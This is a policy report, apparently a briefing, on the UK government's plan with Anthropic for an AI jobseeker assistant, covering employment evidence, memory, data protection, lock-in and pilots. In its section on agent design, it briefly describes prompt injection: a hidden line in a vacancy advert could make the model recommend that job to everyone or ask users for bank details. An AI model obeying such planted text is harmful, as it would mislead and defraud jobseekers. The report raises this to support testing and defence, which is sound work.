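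The economists' explanation is competition between jobseekers. Suppose a town has ten vacancies for delivery drivers and few people have considered them. If an assistant suggests the work to 20 suitable people, several may get jobs sooner, but if it suggests the same work to 300, most of them will waste their time. The Danish data fit this account, because advised jobseekers also did worse in areas where most people had advice than in other areas.

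This complicates the government's Scan, Pilot, Scale method, because even if a small pilot correctly showed that the assistant helps people find work, the benefit could disappear after a national launch. To find out in advance, DSIT would have to invite a small share of jobseekers in some towns and nearly all of them in others, as in the Danish study.

The problem may not arise if few people use the assistant. It would be less severe if the assistant spread its suggestions across occupations, and some researchers have designed recommendation systems to do this. A language model that answers each person separately cannot account for how many others received the same suggestion unless its builders keep count.

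Even if the advice didn't raise overall employment, it might still do some good by changing who gets the jobs. Belot and colleagues argued that it is worthwhile for a long-term unemployed person to get a job even if someone who has just lost theirs has to wait longer, because the newly unemployed person will usually find another fairly soon. Ministers could reasonably agree, but changing who gets the jobs is a more modest aim than reducing unemployment.

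### Employers and poor applications

Recruiters objected to the plan as soon as DSIT announced it in August 2025. Padgett, in *Government to give unemployed AI chatbot helper for 'boring' job applications*, reported critics' fears that it would flood employers with unsuitable applications. Neil Carberry, chief executive of the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, said employers already received hundreds more CVs per vacancy than a few years earlier. He said some applicants now sent 50 applications in a couple of days, where they would once have sent ten good ones. Claire McCartney of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the professional body for human resources, thought AI could help jobseekers but said those who relied on it too much might apply for unsuitable roles. She added that a quarter of companies were trying to limit or monitor applicants' use of AI.

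The government replied that the agent would be optional for jobseekers. This doesn't answer the complaint, because employers would still have to read the results.

DSIT had not clearly promised that the assistant would write job applications. Padgett reported that the agent would "complete job applications", but DSIT's press release referred to completing applications while dealing with public services, which more naturally means applications for things like benefits or licences. In January, neither DSIT nor Anthropic mentioned applications of any kind. "Help to lock down a job" is vague enough to include a cover letter, though, and a general-purpose language model will write one unless its builders prevent it.

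Better advice also does not necessarily lead to more applications. In Edinburgh, Belot and colleagues found that interviews rose with no overall change in the number of applications people sent. The suggestions seem to have changed where people applied more than how often. An assistant that helped users rule out unsuitable vacancies could even reduce the number of applications employers have to read.

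Writing applications for people would be harder to defend. *Labor market signals*, a study that the Journal of Labor Economics accepted in February 2026, reports two field experiments with cover letters. It found that language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvement was mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, and it made the letters a poorer guide to which candidates were strong.

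So if DSIT added this function, jobseekers might gain very little while employers lost a useful way of choosing between them. Many jobseekers already use commercial chatbots for cover letters, and leaving the function out would not stop them. But the government could avoid making the problem worse, particularly as people on Universal Credit may be tempted to send as many applications as possible to satisfy their work coach.

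### Anthropic's warnings about job losses

The other objection was that Anthropic, which was going to help British people find jobs, also expected its technology to remove many of them. The Register's *Anthropic helps UK.gov to build chatbot for job seekers* pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay on the dangers of AI in the same week. He predicted that the short-term effect on workers would be "unusually painful compared to past technologies".

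Someone who expects many people to lose their jobs has a good reason to build tools that help them find new ones. Amodei also said that because AI can do so many kinds of task, people who lose a job will find it harder to move into a similar one, and this affects how such a tool should work.

The Edinburgh and Manchester tools suggested that kind of move by recommending occupations that needed similar skills or that other people had moved into. If AI reduces hiring in a whole family of occupations at once, those suggestions will lead people from one shrinking occupation to another, and the decline will take time to appear in records of past moves.

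Most of the jobs people found in the Manchester trial were in basic manual work, personal services, or sales and customer service. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists ranked customer service representatives, programmers and data entry clerks among the workers most exposed to AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). An assistant built on Anthropic's model should at least take this research into account before recommending a career in a call centre.

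At that point there was little sign that AI had raised unemployment. *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's research by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reported no systematic increase in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Those workers tended to be older, better educated and better paid, and were more often women. In June, Semafor's *Anthropic’s Amodei calls for workers’ rights over AI* still described the evidence on job losses as ambiguous.

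Ministers have responded by pointing to existing services. Asked how job coaches were being trained to help people at risk from AI, Western told the UK Parliament that workers who lost their jobs would get support from work coaches, whose training now covered the growing use of AI. Western also said the government was spending £187 million on digital and AI learning and aimed to train 10 million workers by 2030.

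This is a reasonable response if AI displaces some workers while other employers keep hiring. It would not be enough if AI could replace people across most of the economy. Anthropic acknowledged in a policy paper that retraining and job matching might then fail to restore full employment, and said it would support government measures to slow displacement. The jobseeker assistant is the kind of job-matching tool Anthropic had in mind.

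## January 2026: how the assistant was meant to work and handle personal data

The jobseeker assistant would need facts about each user to tailor its advice, and would have to keep some of them for later visits. Anthropic announced that the assistant would run on Claude and "maintain context across interactions", so that people would not have to start again whenever they returned. It said users would have full control over their data, including what the assistant remembered, and could opt out at any time. Anthropic also promised to handle personal information in line with UK data protection law, as any such service must. In the UK government press release, DSIT called the assistant "entirely optional" but did not mention memory or personal data.

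DSIT already planned for the assistant to have memory when it was looking for a supplier. techUK described the product in the 2025 tender as a system that "takes action, maintains context".

In January, neither partner published a description of the assistant's architecture (its parts, the services it would connect to and the information that would pass between them), and DSIT does not appear to have published one since. In a contract notice, DSIT (2026) recorded paying a supplier £99,000 for cloud engineering on "the GOV.UK Agents initiative" from 27 January, the day of the announcement, to 31 March. The name and dates suggest a connection with the assistant, but DSIT did not state one or describe what the engineers would build. The government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers progress on digital reform in the same quarter, does not mention the assistant.

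The best available guide to how the assistant was meant to work is GOV.UK Chat, which also runs on Claude. GDS described its parts in some detail in a public record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. But GOV.UK Chat only answers questions, so it is a guide to only some of an agent's steps.

### How an agent of this kind works

An agent that advises people typically goes through these steps, although DSIT and Anthropic may have arranged them differently:

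1. The software passes the user's message to the language model, along with standing instructions and anything it has stored about the user.
2. The model identifies missing facts and asks for them.
3. The software searches official guidance and gives the model the most relevant passages.
4. If the agent needs live information, such as vacancies, the model writes a request in a fixed format, perhaps a postcode and an occupation. Ordinary software checks the request, sends it to the right service and returns the result.
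5. The software saves selected facts for the next visit.
6. The model proposes a next step, usually with a link, and waits for the user to respond.

The agent may repeat the middle steps several times before it replies.

The Government Digital Service has already built the second step, asking clarifying questions, into GOV.UK Chat. It did this because people sometimes asked questions that were too ambiguous to answer, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Some of those people also wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which GOV.UK Chat did not offer.

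For the third step, GOV.UK Chat's software divides about 100,000 GOV.UK pages into roughly 700,000 passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question and looks for the passages whose numbers are closest, so someone who types "I got the sack" can find guidance on dismissal. An out-of-date page about a benefit can match a question as well as the page that replaced it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the software then reorders the results by type of document, partly to favour more current pages.

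Engineers can set the firmest limits at the fourth step. If they give the agent no function for submitting a benefit claim, it cannot submit one, whatever the user asks or the model writes. Instructing the model not to submit claims is a weaker limit, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions.

Connecting the assistant to other services also brings in text that the government did not write. GOV.UK Chat uses only GOV.UK pages, but vacancy adverts come from employers and a few fraudsters. A model receives its instructions and its search results as the same kind of text, so a line hidden in an advert might cause it to recommend that job to everyone or ask users for their bank details. DSIT would have to test for this before connecting the assistant to vacancies.

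Small error rates also add up over several steps. If each of the six steps went right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would go right about 74% of the time. Agents can recover from some errors, such as a search that returns nothing. They are much less likely to notice a wrong fact about the user, because the next search will still return sensible results, but for a different kind of person.

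### Memory, control and opting out

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so an assistant can remember someone only if its software saves information and adds it to the model's input on the next visit. The software could save whole conversations, which preserve the context of what people said but also everything they mentioned in passing. Or it could save a short list of facts, such as "lives in Derby" and "has a driving licence".

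Anthropic's promise of control over "what's remembered" fits a list of facts better than a store of old conversations. A user can read 12 short entries and delete one, but few people would search months of conversations for a remark they regret. However, a list depends on the model to choose the right facts and record them accurately.

Deleting an entry may not remove every copy of the information, which can remain in saved conversations, engineers' logs or backups. If the software updates the list from old conversations, it could put the deleted fact back. To give users full control, GDS would therefore have to trace every copy, which is easier if it designs the system to do this from the start.

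Anthropic did not specify whether opting out meant turning off memory, deleting everything already stored, or giving up the assistant altogether. The difference matters to someone who wants advice on leaving a job because of depression but does not want the government to keep a record of the conversation. That person needs to be able to use the assistant with its memory off. Anthropic also did not say whether memory would be on by default, which matters because many people never change default settings.

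DSIT could promise not to make anyone use the assistant, but it does not employ the work coaches who agree claimants' commitments. If a coach could add "use the GOV.UK assistant every week" to those commitments, a person on Universal Credit might risk losing money by refusing. DWP would have to rule this out for the assistant to be optional for the people most likely to need it.

### An invented example: a parent returning to work

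Suppose Claire, a user in Derby, worked as a payroll clerk until her first child was born five years ago. She now has two children, and uses the assistant once in June and again in October. The assistant in this example connects to more services than DSIT or Anthropic promised.

| | First visit, June | Second visit, October |
|---|---|---|
| Claire's request | She wants to go back to office work. She mentions that she looks after two children on her own all week. | She has finished a payroll course and wants to know if she can get help with money while she looks for a job. |
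| What the assistant asks | Where she lives, what work she did and when she can work | How much she has in savings |
| Her answer | Derby, payroll, and mornings only until her younger child starts school in September | £2,000 |
| What it looks up | The job description for payroll work, and refresher courses near Derby | Universal Credit rules for a single parent |
| What it stores | Lives in Derby; former payroll clerk; five years out of work; mornings only; single parent | Finished payroll course; £2,000 in savings |
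| Where it sends her | A course provider and the National Careers Service | The Universal Credit application |

On her first visit, Claire gets a suitable course and the name of a service she may not have heard of. Nothing in the reply suggests a problem, but two of the stored facts will mislead the assistant in October.

The model's summary of Claire's availability, "mornings only", was correct in June. Claire said when this would change, but the model left out the date. If she asks in October about vacancies, the assistant will discard every job with afternoon hours, even though both children will be at school until three by then. She is unlikely to notice, because she cannot see the jobs it left out.

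The model wrongly inferred that Claire was a single parent from her remark about looking after the children on her own. Her husband drives a lorry and is home only at weekends. Couples who live together have to claim Universal Credit jointly, and DWP counts both partners' income and savings, so the assistant may tell Claire that she probably qualifies even if her husband's wages are too high.

Claire would probably discover the mistake from the application form's question about a partner, after wasting an evening. But if the assistant wrongly recorded that a single mother had a well-paid partner, she might never open the form where she would have discovered the error.

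In October, an assistant with no memory would probably have asked about a partner, because it needed to know that to answer the question about money. Memory made the advice worse by making it seem unnecessary to ask about a partner.

Engineers can reduce this risk by storing the date of each fact and whether the user stated it or the model inferred it, showing users the facts behind each answer, and making the assistant check old facts before it uses them. Each check uses up some of the time that memory saves, so it makes sense to confirm only facts that affect a person's income. Claire would not mind confirming that she is married, for example, but would soon tire of being asked to confirm that she lives in Derby.

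### What data protection law requires

The main rules are in the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data protection regulation, and the Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended both. Its core data protection reforms came into force "with minimal notice" on 5 February 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. That was nine days after DSIT and Anthropic announced the assistant, so the amended rules would apply to almost all of its development and to any public launch.

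Most duties fall on the data controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. DSIT is the controller for GOV.UK Chat, according to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025). It would probably have had the same role for the jobseeker assistant when the project began. Anthropic's role is less clear. GDS runs Claude for GOV.UK Chat inside its own cloud account, so users' questions don't reach Anthropic. But Anthropic's engineers were going to work at GDS on the new assistant, and might have needed to read conversations to find out why it made mistakes.

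#### Lawful basis

An organisation needs one of several legal grounds to use personal data. Government departments usually rely on "public task", which covers data use needed for their official functions. DSIT could instead ask users for consent, but consent is valid only if people can refuse without losing out. DSIT would find that harder to show if work coaches expected claimants to use the assistant.

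Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that the Act introduced another ground, "recognised legitimate interests", for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks, so it would make little difference to DSIT here.

#### Health and disability

Information about health, including disability, is special category data, as is information about ethnicity, religion and several other subjects. To use it, DSIT would need to meet a further legal condition, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

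Jobseekers will often mention their health. A remark such as "I can't lift boxes any more because of my back" is useful to a careers adviser and is also special category data. DSIT could reduce the risk by using such remarks during a conversation and then discarding them, though it would still need to meet the extra legal condition for processing this data. But disabled people would then have to explain their condition on every visit, while everyone else benefited from the assistant's memory. It seems better to ask users whether they want the assistant to remember a health condition.

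#### Correction and deletion

People can require a controller to correct inaccurate information, normally within a month. Claire has this right, but it is of little use unless she can see that the assistant has recorded her as a single parent.

The right to deletion under Article 17 of the UK GDPR does not apply to data that an organisation needs for a public task. Users could still object to the processing, and DSIT would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. If DSIT relied on consent instead, users could withdraw it and normally have their data deleted.

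Anthropic's promise of full control could therefore go beyond what the law guarantees users. The promise would be more authoritative in a privacy notice from DSIT, the likely data controller, than in a company's announcement.

#### Automated decisions

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR largely banned organisations from making important decisions about people by automated means alone, as Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains. The 2025 Act replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new rules as more permissive and based on safeguards. An organisation can now automate more of these decisions, but it must tell people about them and let them comment, challenge the result and ask for a human to step in.

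The rules on automated decisions are still stricter for special category data. According to Littler's *Key Provisions of Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the restriction now applies only to significant decisions based entirely or partly on such data, and does not apply if the organisation meets certain conditions. It would cover an automated refusal of a benefit that took account of someone's disability.

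These rules apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Recommending a payroll course would almost never count. Refusing Universal Credit would, but DWP makes that decision. The position is less clear if the assistant tells someone that they probably do not qualify. The safeguards may well not apply, because nobody has formally refused a claim. DSIT would have a much weaker case for calling this guidance if DWP used the assistant's assessment to decide which claims to examine first.

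On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its new guidance, Erskine-Fox reports. GDS was already running a pilot, so it had to interpret the new rules without the regulator's final guidance. Since 19 June, organisations have also had to follow new statutory rules for handling complaints about their use of personal data.

#### Impact assessments

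A controller must assess the risks before starting any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. An assistant that uses new technology to store the health and financial details of unemployed people would almost certainly need such an assessment. The law does not require the controller to publish it. GDS completed one for GOV.UK Chat in September 2025, before the month-long test with the public.

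### What the announcements left open

The day after the announcement, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would protect privacy in partnerships with AI companies on GOV.UK pilots. Lloyd replied in February that suppliers had to comply with data protection law to qualify, and that departmental security teams and data protection officers oversaw pilots in "controlled environments". Lloyd added that the government would expand a pilot only if it brought measurable benefits and fully met data protection standards, and that contracts included break clauses. The answer named the National AI Tender for GOV.UK as one of the government's approaches, so it very likely covered the jobseeker assistant.

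These procedures are sensible, but a jobseeker could not tell from them what would happen to their information. In January, DSIT and Anthropic left several practical questions unanswered, most of which GDS had already answered for GOV.UK Chat.

| Question left open for the jobseeker assistant | GDS's answer for GOV.UK Chat, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Where is the data stored? | In an encrypted database on Amazon's cloud service; GDS uses Claude through Amazon's Irish region |
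| How long is it kept? | 12 months |
| Who can read it? | Members of GDS's AI team with permission |
| Could DWP see it? | GDS has no data-sharing agreements |
| Could it affect a benefit claim? | The tool makes no decisions and does not assist with any |
| Does it train AI models? | GDS does not train the model |

DSIT could not copy these answers unchanged. GOV.UK Chat rejects messages that contain common personal details such as phone numbers, whereas the assistant was supposed to collect and keep facts about people. Twelve months may also be the wrong period for a jobseeker. Someone who finds work has little reason to want DSIT to keep their doubts and failed applications for a year, but someone with a long illness might return after 18 months and be glad not to start again.

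The most important question is whether DWP could see the data, because DWP can cut a claimant's payments. A person might tell the assistant that they had barely looked for work that month because they were exhausted. A good adviser would want to know that, but a claimant who thought their work coach might read it would be wise to leave it out. The assistant would then give worse advice to people on benefits than to people who don't risk losing payments by being honest.

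Data protection law would not necessarily stop DSIT from sharing such conversations with DWP, because it sometimes allows organisations to disclose personal information to detect crime, including benefit fraud. DSIT could still promise not to share conversations routinely and specify when it would make an exception.

Different privacy terms would also apply when the assistant sent someone to another service. DWP's separate Work Hub lets people sign in with GOV.UK One Login. GDS controls the sign-in data, while DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy* says the department "may use your information for any of our purposes". Before sending jobseekers to a service like this, the assistant would need to warn them that its promises about control and deletion did not apply there, since they might reasonably assume otherwise.

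The partners could have ruled out using jobseekers' conversations to train future versions of Claude. Users could reasonably worry about this use, because nobody can reliably remove one person's information from a model after training. A smaller issue would remain even with a clear promise not to train on conversations, because engineers could still read them to test and improve the assistant.

The government usually publishes such details through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public collection of records about its AI tools. In another answer in February, Lloyd described it as the main way the government tells people how AI systems use data. As of early December 2026, DSIT does not appear to have published a transparency record, privacy notice or impact assessment for the jobseeker assistant.

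Some of these documents may nevertheless exist. If GDS collected personal data from people in its pilot, the law required it to tell them how it would use the data, and it could have done so in a notice that only they saw. Even if the pilot was small, that is a poor reason for not publishing a record, because DSIT published one for GOV.UK Chat when it planned to test that tool on no more than 2,000 people for four weeks.

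Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* criticises the lack of transparency about how AI models in public services store and process data. This criticism is fair for the jobseeker assistant, but less so for GOV.UK Chat. The government was also more specific when it announced a different AI project for young jobseekers in November 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work*, 2026). It promised to have data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments in place before anyone used personal information for the project, and to leave decisions about a young person's support to trained professionals. DSIT could have made similar promises about the jobseeker assistant in January, even if it had not yet settled the design.

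## January 2026: who would build it, the rollout plan and uses beyond employment

Engineers from Anthropic were to build the jobseeker assistant alongside civil servants and software developers at GDS. Anthropic said they would stay "throughout the engagement" so that the government could then "independently maintain the system". Neither partner said how many engineers would take part, who would lead the team or when the engagement would end.

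Anthropic had a smaller role in GOV.UK Chat. According to DSIT's public record of that tool, civil servants built it, while Anthropic commented on GDS's plans and gave some engineering support.

The 2025 tender gives some idea of how the new team might have divided the work. Under that tender, the main partner would focus on the areas of highest technical risk, which techUK listed as advanced AI reasoning and integration. Anthropic's engineers would then have spent much of their time getting Claude to choose sensible steps, such as asking about savings before discussing Universal Credit. GDS staff knew how GOV.UK publishes its guidance and which department to call when a page is wrong.

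### What GDS could run without Anthropic

Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK, went a little further than the announcement, saying civil servants should be able to "independently maintain and evolve the system" (HTN, *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant*, 2026). Maintenance could include correcting the assistant when DWP changes a savings limit, or repairing a course search after a college changes its website. To evolve the assistant, perhaps by adding housing advice, GDS would need people who understood why the team had designed it as it did.

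| Part of the assistant | Could GDS take it over? | What GDS would need |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the conversation | Yes | Developers who know the code |
| Instructions to the model | Yes | Staff who can test changes of wording |
| Links to other services | Mostly | Continued consent from the bodies that run them |
| Stored facts about users | Yes | A secure database and a legal basis for keeping them |
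| Test questions and ideal answers | Yes | Experts to update them when rules change |
| Claude | No | A contract with Anthropic or a cloud company that offers Claude |

In August 2025 the government promised to keep ownership of the product. In February 2026 Lloyd said the government retained the intellectual property in such pilots "to prevent vendor lock-in", where a customer stays with a supplier because switching would be too expensive.

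After a handover, GDS would need to know why the assistant's instructions were written, as well as own the files. For example, if an instruction telling Claude to ask about a partner before discussing benefits had been added because the assistant misled 30 test users, a new GDS developer who didn't know this might delete it as clutter. Tests based on those 30 failures may be the most valuable thing Anthropic's engineers could leave behind, because the developer would find out within minutes that the instruction was needed.

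### Would GDS depend on Anthropic?

There is a reasonable case that GDS would not become locked in to Anthropic. It had already moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's models to Claude and kept its own software. It has not trained or altered Claude for that tool, so it would lose no such work by leaving. It also uses Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several companies, and could try some of the alternatives there. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge argues that a government that owns its data infrastructure can switch providers. If GDS holds the stored facts about jobseekers and controls the links to other services, Anthropic cannot use either to keep the contract.

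But Anthropic decides how long each version of Claude stays available. In October 2025 GOV.UK Chat used Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gave notice on 14 April 2026 that it would withdraw that version, and did so on 15 June. Those dates apply to Anthropic's own service, and Amazon sets separate ones for Bedrock. GDS may therefore have had more than two months to replace the model, but it could not keep it indefinitely.

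Anthropic advises customers to test their software on newer models well before it retires the old one. GDS would have to repeat much of its testing every year or so, even if it were happy with the model it had. This would be inconvenient, but it would force GDS to keep its tests in working order. Each time Anthropic withdrew a model, GDS could then run the same tests on competitors' models as well as on the next Claude.

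The likely replacements are also American, which is a harder problem. Hersey (2025), in *UK government’s flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust*, complained that GOV.UK Chat appeared to rely entirely on US technology, hosted in Ireland. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) argues more broadly that British public services choose established technology companies by default, which leaves British AI firms without large early customers. It asks whether the government's spending on AI will produce sovereignty or "managed dependence".

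Ministers were aware of the tension. The day after the announcement, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in a speech at Bloomberg that Britain must not be "over reliant on other countries" for technologies its prosperity depends on (Kendall, 2026). In February, Narayan acknowledged that US companies provided most of the leading models and said the government wanted access to the best ones while protecting national interests.

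The arrangement protects the government fairly well if Anthropic raises its prices or its models fall behind, because other companies sell similar models. It offers little protection against US government decisions. According to Computer Weekly, the US restricted access to Anthropic's latest models later in 2026.

### Replacing Claude

If GDS wanted to switch models, it could keep some of the assistant unchanged. In GOV.UK Chat, a separate Amazon model converts guidance pages into the numbers that the search uses, so GDS could replace Claude without rebuilding the index. Users' stored facts would also remain in the database.

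The developers would first connect the new model and adapt the format of its search requests. They would then revise the instructions, which developers usually refine by trial and error on one model. A warning that stops Claude from guessing benefit amounts might make a different model refuse to discuss money at all.

They would also have to replace Claude in its less visible tasks. In GOV.UK Chat, it sorts incoming questions by type and helps check finished answers against GDS's standards. The new model might write better answers but be worse at spotting bad ones. In that case, GDS could keep Claude for the checking and pay two suppliers.

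The next step is testing. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service (GDS) keeps one set of questions with ideal answers and another set labelled by category. It measures whether answers are accurate, complete, in line with GOV.UK guidance, and consistent when a question is repeated. It uses a language model to mark some of the answers. GDS would need to keep that marker the same during a switch, or it could not tell whether the answers had improved or the marking had become more generous.

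Content designers and specialists from other departments also check GOV.UK Chat's answers, and the AI Security Institute and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence have tried to make it give answers it shouldn't. A new model could have weaknesses that Claude did not, so both kinds of check would need repeating.

With an agent, GDS would have to test whole conversations too. Two models might both give the correct savings limit for Universal Credit, but only one might check whether the user lives with a partner. The new model would also use notes that Claude had written. It might treat "mornings only" as a permanent restriction where Claude had treated it as a preference, and change which vacancies people saw without telling them. GDS could look for such differences by testing both models with the same invented users, including notes from several visits, and comparing their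 recommendations.

The safest last step is to move a small share of users to the new model while keeping the old one as a fallback. This requires both models to be available, so GDS would need to start well before the old one's withdrawal date. A team with up-to-date tests could probably complete the whole change in a few months, but without those tests it would have to rebuild much of the assistant.

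### The £99,000 contract with Mthree

DSIT was also paying for engineering from Mthree Corporate Consulting, which supplies technology staff. It awarded the company the "GOV.UK Agents" contract, worth up to £99,000, the day before the announcement. The contract ran from 27 January to 31 March 2026.

Under DSIT's *G-Cloud 14 Call-Off Contract*, Mthree would begin by sending two senior developers to help GDS build the "Once Platform", which includes a store of user data and a "business layer". They would also work on personalised notifications in the GOV.UK app, including a secure way to authorise the use of people's data and a channel for exchanges between departments.

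Some of the code is public on the code-sharing site GitHub, where GovUK-Once describes the data store as a platform for "GOV.UK personalisation". It also lists prototypes of a chat tool about eligibility and of a way to connect people to further help when a chat cannot give a satisfactory answer. The business layer is called FLEX, according to GovUK-Once's *FLEX (Federated Logic and Events eXchange System)*. The name suggests that it passes information between the app and departments' own systems.

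The contract is probably connected with the jobseeker assistant. Its name and dates suggest this, and Mthree's work included the GOV.UK app, where DSIT had planned in its tender to put the assistant. An assistant with memory also needs somewhere to store facts about its users, and techUK had forecast paid contracts for data engineering and infrastructure.

But DSIT's order form mentions neither Anthropic nor jobseekers, and the app could use the same platform for simpler tasks, such as reminding drivers to renew their vehicle tax. Most likely, Mthree's developers worked on shared foundations that the assistant could use, while others worked on the assistant itself.

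If both developers worked full-time until the end of March, DSIT paid up to about £1,080 a day for each. At that rate, three engineers would cost roughly £700,000 for a year, a rough indication of the value of Anthropic's contribution if it worked unpaid, as the tender specified.

The contract also shows how DSIT can secure a handover. It required Mthree to share its knowledge throughout and finish with a complete handover, and it gave DSIT ownership of everything Mthree produced. Independent maintenance is a goal of the Anthropic project, and similar terms would oblige Anthropic to support it. DSIT may have agreed such terms, but it has not published any.

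### The rollout plan

In the UK government's January press release, DSIT said it expected a pilot to begin "later this year". Anthropic said that testing and revision would follow before any wider release. Neither announcement repeated the August 2025 target of a national rollout from the end of 2027. GDS was already running the pilot when Murray answered Parliament in March.

DSIT and Anthropic did not publish how many people would take part, where they would live, what would count as success or what would make the partners stop. Lloyd said in February that decisions to expand pilots depended on "defined evaluation criteria", so DSIT may have settled some of this privately, though unpublished criteria are easy to change.

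The number of users limits what a pilot can show. Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no seriously wrong advice about benefits. They can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough to continue a small trial, but at a 1% rate, a million conversations would include 10,000 with seriously wrong advice. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the experts would need about 3,000 conversations without a serious error. An effect on employment would be even harder to detect, as in the Edinburgh trial.

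Where the pilot runs would also affect its results. An assistant can suggest dozens of courses and employers within a short bus ride in central Manchester, but the same advice could be useless in a Lincolnshire village where the last bus leaves at five. A pilot confined to England would not show whether the assistant could direct people in Wales to the separate Welsh careers service.

A stopping rule can be simple. DSIT could have promised to pause the pilot if wrong advice caused anyone to lose a benefit payment, and to end it if users found the right service no more often than people using the ordinary website. Neither rule depends on the final design, so DSIT could have published both in January.

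Even a good result would not guarantee a national service. In *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), GDS reviewed a group of AI projects across government and concluded that departments could run pilots well, but expanding them was "slow and resource intensive". Teams struggled to show early on that their tools were worth having, and many ran into procurement limits or found that their data was not ready.

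The jobseeker assistant could run into all of these problems, because its benefits might take months to appear, a national version would probably need another tender, and much of the information it needed belonged to other organisations. But GDS decided after the review to concentrate on fewer, larger projects with departments, and an assistant meant to cover many public services could fit that approach well.

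### Moving home and other life moments

DSIT and Anthropic presented employment as the assistant's first use. DSIT said the assistant would support people through "crucial life moments, starting with job seekers". Neither named the next use, but in August 2025 the UK government had given the example of moving home, where an agent could change the address on a person's digital driving licence, register them with a new GP and put them on the electoral register in the right constituency.

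PoliticsHome's *Next generation digital government* points out that people who move and give their new address to HMRC, the tax authority, still have to tell DWP and the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) separately. Managing a long-term condition or disability can take even more admin. A government review found that it involves more than 40 services across nine organisations, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government's 'once only' rule*.

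The three moving-home tasks look alike, but each would require something different from the assistant:

| Task | Who handles it | Whose record is it? | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a driving licence address | DVLA | DVLA must find the right licence holder | Which address to use, if they have two |
| Register with a GP in England | The surgery | No proof of identity required, but the NHS must find the right medical record | Which surgery to join |
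| Register to vote | The local council | The council checks details such as a National Insurance number | Whether to appear on the open register, which anyone can buy |

#### Identity checks

The assistant could give careers advice without knowing for certain who a user was. Someone who lied about their qualifications would mostly waste their own time. Changing a driving licence is riskier, because a thief with a stolen phone could have the new licence sent to another address.

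GOV.UK One Login already distinguishes between these cases. People can manage GOV.UK email alerts just by signing in, but must prove their identity to request a basic criminal record check, according to the UK government's response to a consultation. The assistant could likewise ask for proof of identity only when a task required it. People without a passport or driving licence may find it harder to prove their identity, so some who could use the careers advice might be unable to use the features that require proof.

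#### Data sharing

The assistant would also need permission to exchange information with each organisation. The Digital Economy Act register lists a formal data-sharing agreement between GDS and HMRC, *Exchange of data between HMRC and GDS to support Identity Verification*, just for checking the identity of people who use online tax services. To help people move home, GDS would need arrangements with DVLA, the NHS and hundreds of councils. It would also have to limit the data each received, since a GP doesn't need someone's driving licence number.

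DVLA is the most promising place to start. GDS's roadmap page *GOV.UK app* describes work with DVLA to link digital driving licences to the app, and a plan to add more driver and vehicle information by March 2027. GP surgeries would be harder, because there are thousands of them and a surgery can turn someone away if its list is full. The assistant would have to notice the refusal, tell the user and help them choose another surgery.

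#### Permission to act

A user who tells the assistant "I've moved, please update everything" has not given it enough information. A student who leaves Derby for university in Leeds may want a GP in Leeds but prefer to keep their parents' address on their driving licence. The student can also register to vote at both addresses. If the assistant changed all three records to the Leeds address, it would follow the request but get the driving licence and voter registration wrong.

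If the assistant treated a change of address as one task, it could reveal where a woman who has left a violent partner now lives. She may want her doctor to have her new address but need to register to vote anonymously, because members of the public can inspect the electoral register.

The assistant would also need to check whose permission it had. A husband could ask it to update the whole family's records, but each adult has to register to vote individually. His wife would need to make her own application, even if the assistant already had her name and date of birth from an earlier conversation with him.

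GDS could deal with most of this by making the assistant ask before each change, show the user exactly what it was about to send, and record what they approved. That would take longer than pressing a single button, but less time than finding and filling in three separate forms.

Some of this may not need an AI agent. The government already runs Tell Us Once, which lets people report a death to most government organisations in one go, and a similar form could send a new address to the organisations a user selects. Ordinary software would do that more cheaply and would not misread the request. An agent would be more useful for parts of a move that depend on personal circumstances, such as working out whether a higher rent changes someone's Universal Credit, or finding a GP surgery that is accepting patients and that they can reach without a car.

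## GOV.UK Chat, 2024 to May 2026: test results from a simpler assistant

GDS has published far more about how well GOV.UK Chat works than about the jobseeker assistant. But GOV.UK Chat only answers questions, which is the easiest part of the jobseeker assistant's work, so its results are a guide only to that part.

### An early experiment and two pilots

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 using OpenAI's technology and later invited 1,000 people to try it. The answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Some users also dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. People may therefore believe a government chatbot's answer about a benefit when they would double-check the same answer from ChatGPT.

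GDS then ran two larger pilots. The first covered only business questions (Government Digital Service, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

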